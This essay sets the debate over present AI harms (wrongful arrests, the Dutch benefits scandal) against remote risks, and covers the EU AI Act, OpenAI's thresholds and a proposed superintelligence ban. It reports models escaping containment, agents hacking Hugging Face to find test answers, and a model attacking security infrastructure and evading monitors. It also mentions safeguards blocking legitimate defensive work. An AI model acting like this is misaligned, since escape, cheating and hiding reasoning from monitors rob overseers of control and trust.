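# How people weigh remote AI risks against harms from AI systems already in use

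## What are the two kinds of AI risk, and why are they set against each other?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies and public bodies use every day already harm some people. Future systems that are much more capable may also do harm. Researchers, officials and AI companies have argued for at least a decade about which kind of harm deserves more attention, money and legislation, and some on each side think the other side's concern is a mistake.

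A case from Kentucky shows the first kind of harm. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. His later lawsuit accuses a police detective of relying only on a face-recognition match, although the detective's department allows such a match only as a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, and McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a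 woman who spent six months in jail.

Jacob Coxon warned of the second kind of risk in September 2026 on leaving Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon expects future systems to be able to break into any computer, transform whole fields overnight, and gain power and resources of their own. The fear is that people could lose control of such systems, which might act against the wishes of those responsible for them and be hard for anyone to stop.

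Osorio's arrest is a present harm, an observable harm caused by AI systems now in use. Coxon describes a remote risk, a possible harm expected mainly from AI systems more capable than today's. "Remote" here refers to capability, so the term applies whether someone expects such systems in eighteen months or in 2080.

A risk is speculative when the harm has not yet occurred, so estimates of its probability rest on argument and indirect evidence. The word does not mean false, though people often use it as a put-down. In 1944, the destruction of a city by a single bomb was speculative in this sense. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as through a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Not every remote risk is existential. If a future AI system helped criminals empty half the world's bank accounts, the result would be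 terrible, but humanity would recover.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" confuse matters

Much of the literature uses the terms "near-term" and "long-term" AI issues instead. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that the meaning of these terms shifted from author to author, and sometimes within a single definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also considered how well the problems are understood, calling the longer-term concerns "less certain". Edward Parson and colleagues considered the size of the risk, placing existential risks at the far end.

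Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four things that the pair runs together:

- capability: how advanced the AI system in question is;
- impact: whether its effects on society fall at once or much further into the future;
- certainty: how well people understand those effects, as against having to guess at them;
- extremity: how large the effects are.

All four are matters of degree, and they don't always rise and fall together. For example, Chicago used computer-made "heat maps" to try to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study cited by Crawford and Calo (2016) found that the maps made certain people more likely to be targeted by the police and did not reduce crime. The system has low capability by current standards, but its effects could outlast it by a generation if every extra police stop leaves a record, and those records feed the next version of the software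 and follow people into job interviews and loan applications. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the same worry more generally, asking whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. Researchers have measured the effect on policing, but the later effects are guesswork.

Suppose that next year a company releases a model much better at hacking than any before it, and within a week somebody uses it to shut down hospitals across a continent. The disaster is enormous, it comes from a more advanced system, and today it is uncertain. Under Brundage's wording, it counts as a long-term issue even though it is a year away.

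This confusion has caused problems. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the idea that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, which is best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not assume it will arrive soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem now, and that the picture of two opposed camps kept them from seeing this. They add that sorting risks into two categories leads researchers to neglect those in between, such as AI's effects on particular industries and institutions five or ten years from now.

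A person's choice of topic also doesn't reveal the reason for it. One researcher may study present harms because they believe we owe more to people now alive, another because advanced AI seems very far off or impossible to predict, and a third because today's problems seem as serious as any future ones. These three would probably respond quite differently if a much more capable system appeared next spring. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the camps perhaps disagree mostly because of a tension between two reasonable motives, to work on what may be most extreme and to work on what is certain and well understood. These motives conflict because the largest dangers tend to have the least direct evidence.

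### Two communities

Two research communities have formed around these concerns. AI ethics researchers focus on fairness, accountability and present harms, and they usually look for the cause of a harm in the institutions around a system as well as in the software. AI safety researchers focus on the reliability and control of increasingly capable systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the existential risk from machines that surpass human intelligence.

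People disagree even about the names. If safety means preventing harm from AI, then bias, misinformation and loss of privacy belong to it as much as a rogue superintelligence does. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticises researchers and organisations that sideline those three topics by equating the field with long-term catastrophe.

The two communities mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83 percent of co-authorship ties link researchers in the same community. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far they engage with the other field. It classed 95.4 percent as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. The first figure needs some care because it includes technical papers that had no reason to mention the other field. Still, the small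 number of hostile papers suggests that most of the fight has taken place outside research papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a fight over scarce resources, including attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety research overtook ethics research between 2020 and 2025, growing from 0.5 percent to 6.4 percent of the total.

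### The quarrel from 2016 to 2023

Crawford and Calo made an early and influential version of the complaint against remote risks in *Nature* in October 2016. They had helped organise four workshops for the White House on the future of AI and came away convinced that the field had a "blind spot". Hospitals and courts were already using autonomous systems, but nobody had an agreed method for assessing how those systems affect people over time. Meanwhile, they wrote, hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, especially one in which a highly intelligent machine rules or destroys humanity.

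Crawford and Calo cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that software judges used to estimate the risk of reoffending wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants. They also described a program for predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The program had learned from records of patients who needed further care, and people with asthma rarely appeared in those records because the hospital had always moved them straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to invest much more in studying how deployed systems affect all parties, but they did not try to show that superintelligence was impossible.

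The argument reached a far larger public in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might replace us. Their first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models, to support the claim that AI poses "profound risks".

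Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They named three harms that were already happening: the exploitation of workers together with mass theft of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" misplaces the blame, because the companies that build a system are responsible for it, not the system itself. They called for regulation that forces companies to disclose their training data and model designs. The two texts overlap, since the letter's signatories also asked for auditing and for liability when AI causes harm, but the two groups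 put different dangers first.

In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded similarly to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about advanced AI. They asked readers to recognise when science fiction is "dressed up as science" and to turn to the problems of today. Two weeks later, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing.

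In late June, *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which ended by calling narratives about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive". Price and Connelly (2023) quoted those lines in *Nature and the Machines* and answered that people can worry about two things at once. They also cited a rule from risk management that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price had directed a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which Connelly led at the time. From the safety side, Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argued for talking about present harms too.

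Others were less conciliatory. Asked that year about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva quotes both men and objects that such a ranking settles in advance "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Much of the ethics side's anger rests on the factual claim that concern about remote risks draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this claim the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

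### September 2026

Fears about safety have taken over the public debate at least once a year since the pause letter, according to *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* by Sinha (2026), who is critical of such language. The 2026 episode began in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of their testing environments and into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

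Coxon's resignation followed on 7 or 8 September (reports differ). He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and in a long post on X he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports his view that OpenAI staff had not taken in what is at stake, whereas Anthropic staff understood the risks and raced anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. By then the post had over 115 million views.

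People still at the company backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance of that at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

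Hubinger's estimate is a personal judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. It also doesn't fit the old terms well. The harm he has in mind is speculative and as extreme as any could be, and it would come from systems more capable than today's, yet most people now alive would expect to still be alive when it happened.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, reproduced Hubinger's post two days after Coxon's announcement. He treats the post as good evidence of what people inside these companies believe but much weaker evidence about the world, since their expertise is technical. Marcus holds that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real. He also holds that a decade of doomsday talk has made matters worse by drawing investors' money to the companies that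 the people doing the talking fear. He grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, but he has never seen anyone explain to his satisfaction how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive to take over, would kill every human being.

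## What makes an AI system dangerous?

Two people can agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether dangerous AI exists, because "dangerous" has at least four meanings. A system may be dangerous because of its capability, which is what it can do, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the chance. The danger may also come from its use, meaning where people use it, for what, and on whom. Or it may come from the system's access and autonomy, meaning which computers, accounts and machines it can reach, and how long it can act before a person checks on it.

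People judge one another in much the same ways. A locksmith can open your front door, but how much that should worry you depends on whether he is honest, whether you called him, and whether you have left him alone with your safe.

### Testing the four accounts

Capability is the easiest of the four to check before anyone gets hurt. A company can test in the laboratory whether a model can break into a well-defended computer. But a system with very little capability can still ruin many lives, as happened in the Netherlands.

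In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began to use a risk-scoring system on applications for childcare benefit. The software scored each application on indicators that included whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. Officials then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, without knowing the reasons for the scores. Parents under suspicion often lost their payments. Under the strict reading of the law at the time, a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit because of a small error, and many debts ran to tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its discriminatory handling of nationality data.

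The software sorted forms, a very modest ability, and was only part of the cause. Officials had picked out whole groups of parents for fraud investigations by other means, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule came from the law and the courts that upheld it. If the rule had been gentler and an official could have seen and questioned the score, the same ranking might have led to a letter asking for a missing receipt.

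On one view, how dangerous an AI system is depends on how it is used, and engineers have long worked in a similar way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Safety work on the most advanced models, they write, typically looks at matters beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control. The use-based view is hard to apply to these models because someone has to choose a use before anyone can assess it, and a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer never hears about.

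A model can be more dangerous than an earlier one in capability but safer in propensity. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested a new model, Astra, which is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers set very hard hacking tasks and left some of the surrounding security infrastructure vulnerable, to see whether a model would attack it instead of doing the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Sol did so in 56 percent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

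Good behaviour does not fully guarantee safety, though. A model that faithfully does what its user wants will also help a criminal, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. Tests of propensity can also miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in the written reasoning that the company's monitors read, and that Astra could sometimes evade those monitors when testers asked it to.

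A model that can only return text to one reader can do harm only through that reader. If the same model has an email account, a company credit card and a server, and is left running all weekend, a mistake that would have been a silly sentence on a screen can become a payment to the wrong person. But access doesn't fully explain what makes a system dangerous either, since a spam filter reads everybody's mail and works for years without supervision, and hardly anyone fears it.

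### Is safety a property of the model?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a well-known case for the use account in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in March 2024. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningless unless it specifies a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. A language model can write a persuasive phishing email, but the text might contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is on the linked web page, which isn't shown to the model. So a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails to be certain that it never writes a phishing email. They conclude that the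 main defences should be email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work equally well against phishing emails written by people.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, they argue, and the hard parts for a would-be terrorist are getting the materials, keeping cells alive in the laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask a model concern ordinary biology. Even a model that refused to write anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

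The two authors say their claim mostly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that some material, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They first said the same of intimate images made without a person's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They now use that example to support their claim, adding that a developer may reasonably block all nudes anyway, because refusing to make nudes harms society much less than refusing to write emails.

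A reply two months later, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This seems right, and the case for it gets stronger as models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bioterrorism depends on the laboratory work staying hard. One of the danger levels OpenAI has defined covers a model that, once someone connects it to the right equipment, could carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human help. Such a model would remove the difficulty their argument depends on. Its ability would be hazardous in almost any setting, because very few people would have a legitimate need for it and defences outside the model, such as vaccines, could take months to arrive.

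Hacking is a more mixed case, because an engineer who wants to repair a flaw asks a model for much the same thing as a thief who wants to exploit it. OpenAI's plans for Astra support both sides of the argument. The company found that the model was hazardous by testing it, without considering any particular customer. But much of the company's response depends on who is using the model. It planned to open Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to people doing defensive work, and it set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. Those measures supply some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive work, which is the kind of error Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

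### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classifies AI by both use and capability. A system counts as high-risk if its purpose appears on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, policing and migration, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The list also covers AI systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so a modern version of the Dutch system would probably fall under it, however simple the software. High-risk systems are allowed, but their providers have to manage the risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

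General-purpose models have no single purpose to check against a list, so the Act classifies them by capability, using the amount of computation as a proxy. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to health, security, rights or society, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers can count operations before training ends, and more computation has usually produced more capable models. However, a better training method can produce the same capability with fewer operations, and the count doesn't show what the model will do or for whom. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing such a number and had settled on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily". The same complaint applies to the EU's figure, which is ten times lower. Under the Act, a company may still argue that its model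 is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its autonomy and the tools it can reach.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due on that second date as well, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU's rules for models that might one day cause a large-scale disaster therefore took effect more than two years ahead of its rules for systems like the one that had already brought down a Dutch government. (Older laws on data protection and discrimination apply to such systems in the meantime.)

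### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels

AI companies' safety policies rely mostly on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a law or company policy treats a system as dangerous and requires safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The policy covers only "severe harm", which by OpenAI's definition means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars.

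A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021, while a Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a model can reach High by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit flaws of every severity, unknown to the software's makers, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

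OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, because someone could steal the model or the model could do damage from inside the company.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra was at the Critical level, but it no longer had good grounds to believe that the model was below it. The company tightened security around Astra and paused any internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements.

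By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra also did far better than Sol on this test, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another exercise it devised an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

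OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company can therefore still release a model rated Critical, but it must show that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its evidence for Astra concerned the other kinds of danger: Astra stays within its instructions more reliably than Sol, monitors can stop it, and only some users get its strongest functions. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The other layers of protection would have to catch the rest, about one request in twelve.

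OpenAI makes these judgements itself. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders may reject its advice, although a board committee oversees the decisions. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether models met the thresholds, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article for the campaign group ControlAI.

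### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 goes much further and would permanently ban superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The bill would also halt work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as in the EU, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set rules. The bill "faces long odds" in Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

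The bill's list of six "precursor" traits, described as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, matters most for existing systems. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions another, the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* reports that Sanders' office has separately named the ability to subvert shutdown commands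 as a trait the bill targets.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that these traits fit AI already in use. It cites the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Company figures also support the objection. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

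The objection is factually correct, and the bill's wording strengthens it. OpenAI's thresholds specify how much help a model gives, to whom, and compared with what. The phrase "deceive humans", at least as Roll Call reports it, has no such measure, and any chatbot that can bluff at poker would seem to qualify. But the objection is a problem only for someone who thinks the danger lies entirely in the future. Sanders and Casar presented the abilities of current models as a reason to act, so they are unlikely to be surprised that their bill covers those models.

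Reason also complains that the bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for any harm they have done. Laws already treat some things this way. Nobody may keep a homemade nuclear weapon, even with peaceful intentions, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, compares the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing one. The comparison works for an ability with almost no innocent use, but it works badly for the ability to automate research, which might also help a team find a safer way to train the next model.

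### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies each account to four very different systems.

| System | Capability | Propensity | Use | Access and autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits software | Harmless: it ranked forms | Biased scores, but no actions of its own | Dangerous | Low: officials made the decisions |
| Public chatbot | Depends on the model behind it | Often errs; may refuse harmful requests | Ranges from trivial to serious | Low if it only returns text |
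| Very capable model in a laboratory | Dangerous | Uncertain, even after testing | Little risk: it has no customers | Depends on how well the laboratory isolates it |
| Hypothetical superintelligence | Dangerous by definition | Unknown, and decisive | Hard to apply | High, if it can get past barriers |

The Dutch software would have fallen far short of a company's capability threshold. OpenAI tracks a risk only if, among other things, it is severe by the company's definition and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. A tax office could have wrongly accused thousands of parents long before then, using only paper records. OpenAI says that it has other safeguards for lesser harms and that it deliberately set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is reasonable for one policy, but as a general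 definition of dangerous AI it would exclude nearly every harm that the AI ethics community studies.

A public chatbot can be dangerous in all four ways or in none, depending on which chatbot it is, what it is used for and whom it affects. Its errors hardly matter when it helps someone choose a film, but they do matter when it tells a voter the wrong date for an election. Narayanan and Kapoor mention an investigation which found that most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly, and they accept that it makes sense to study the model itself for harms of this sort.

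The accounts differ most over models that are still inside a laboratory. Such a model has no customers and makes no decisions about anybody's benefits, so under the use account there is little to worry about. The EU's Act likewise largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Yet OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warns that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. In the summer of 2026, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

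This case also shows that capability and access are not independent. The restrictions on a model consist largely of software, so a model that is good at finding software flaws may be able to find flaws in them. OpenAI's framework likewise says that a model that could bypass isolation or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks. Officials could have stopped the harm from the Dutch software at any time by ignoring the scores, but nobody can simply assume that the people in charge of a very capable model would keep such a choice. The use account therefore works well for weak systems and less well for strong ones.

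For a superintelligence, the answer depends heavily on the definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines it as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which no current system is. Under the bill, a system need only exceed people in most domains or tasks. The sponsors' summary required even less, that a system can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of them, and a lawyer could argue that today's best models already do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect people and organisations to keep control of even much more advanced AI. If they are right, the use account will still apply to strong systems.

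Whether dangerous AI already exists therefore depends a good deal on how a person defines it. If harmful use is enough, it has existed since at least 2013, when the Dutch tax authority began using its scoring system. If the system must be able to attack well-defended computers without human help, OpenAI confirmed the first case among its own models on 1 September 2026. If the system must be smarter than people at everything, dangerous AI does not exist yet. The definition also determines what a person will accept as evidence. Someone who defines danger by harmful use will see a wrongful arrest like Osorio's as a clear example of dangerous AI, and a perfect score on a hacking test as at most a warning. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of capability will see the test score as the important result and the arrest as a policing problem.

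## Is dangerous AI far in the future?

In 2015 a reporter asked Andrew Ng about warnings that AI might wipe out the human race. Ng had built AI systems at Google and was then doing the same at Baidu, the Chinese search company. He compared working to prevent this to "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People may one day live on Mars and die there of pollution, he said, but nobody can work productively on that problem today. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he thought that an evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

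Ng's remark is a famous version of the argument from distance, according to which dangerous AI is far in the future and therefore deserves little attention now. The argument combines three claims: that the danger is far off, that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, and that a far-off danger matters less than a near one. A person can accept one of these without the others. For example, astronomers who found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2150 would agree that the collision was far off, but they would still start working to prevent it immediately.

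Ng's main argument was that he saw no useful work to do. He called the danger "just so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread about the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one commenter separates this objection from the question of how soon the danger might come. Stuart Russell's reply to Ng is also about whether the work can wait. This section examines only the claim that the danger is far off.

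### Reasons to think it is far off

Ng's own reason was that AI lacked abilities that people have. He said human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". He pointed to software that translated between English and Chinese. It had processed nearly all the text that exists in both languages but still translated much worse than a person who had seen a fraction of that text. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way.

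Translation software has improved greatly since then, but part of Ng's point still holds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence soon, but he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. He also grants that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't edit his videos.

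Models also seem to lack judgement. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely cause is the way developers train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, works best when a computer can check the answer straight away. A computer can do this for a proof or a program, but it may take years to find out whether a research project was worth starting.

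Another reason to think dangerous AI is far off is that society adopts new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and getting people and businesses to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. If a laboratory built a model that read X-rays perfectly, somebody would still have to turn it into a product, get it approved, sell it to hospitals and persuade radiologists to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They call this the median outcome and do not put probabilities on it.

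In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less than many people fear. This is persuasive for job losses, which Ng considered a bigger worry than evil machines. Software can't replace a clerk until an employer starts using it. The argument is much less persuasive for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in a safety exercise. A criminal gang needs only one copy of a model that is good at hacking, and can use it even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI.

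Narayanan (2026) has since said, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. How far off the danger is therefore depends a good deal on how close recursive self-improvement is.

The last reason is that many past predictions about the arrival of powerful AI have been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses include a prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than every human by the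 end of 2025.

Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site picks the "loudest" ones, which are probably the least careful. One of the misses was also only slightly early. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, which the site marks as wrong. Narayanan wrote in a 2026 note that many companies and teams had since basically reached 100 percent.

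### Reasons to think it is near

The best-known evidence that dangerous AI is near is METR's measurement of "time horizons". METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon at the start of 2026 was about five hours, and that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

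If the horizon is H hours now and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) hours after t months. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months would reach about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in a year. Forecasters who expect powerful AI soon often start from this kind of calculation.

One problem with the calculation is that it treats every doubling as an equal step, when some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take half an hour. A model that goes from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

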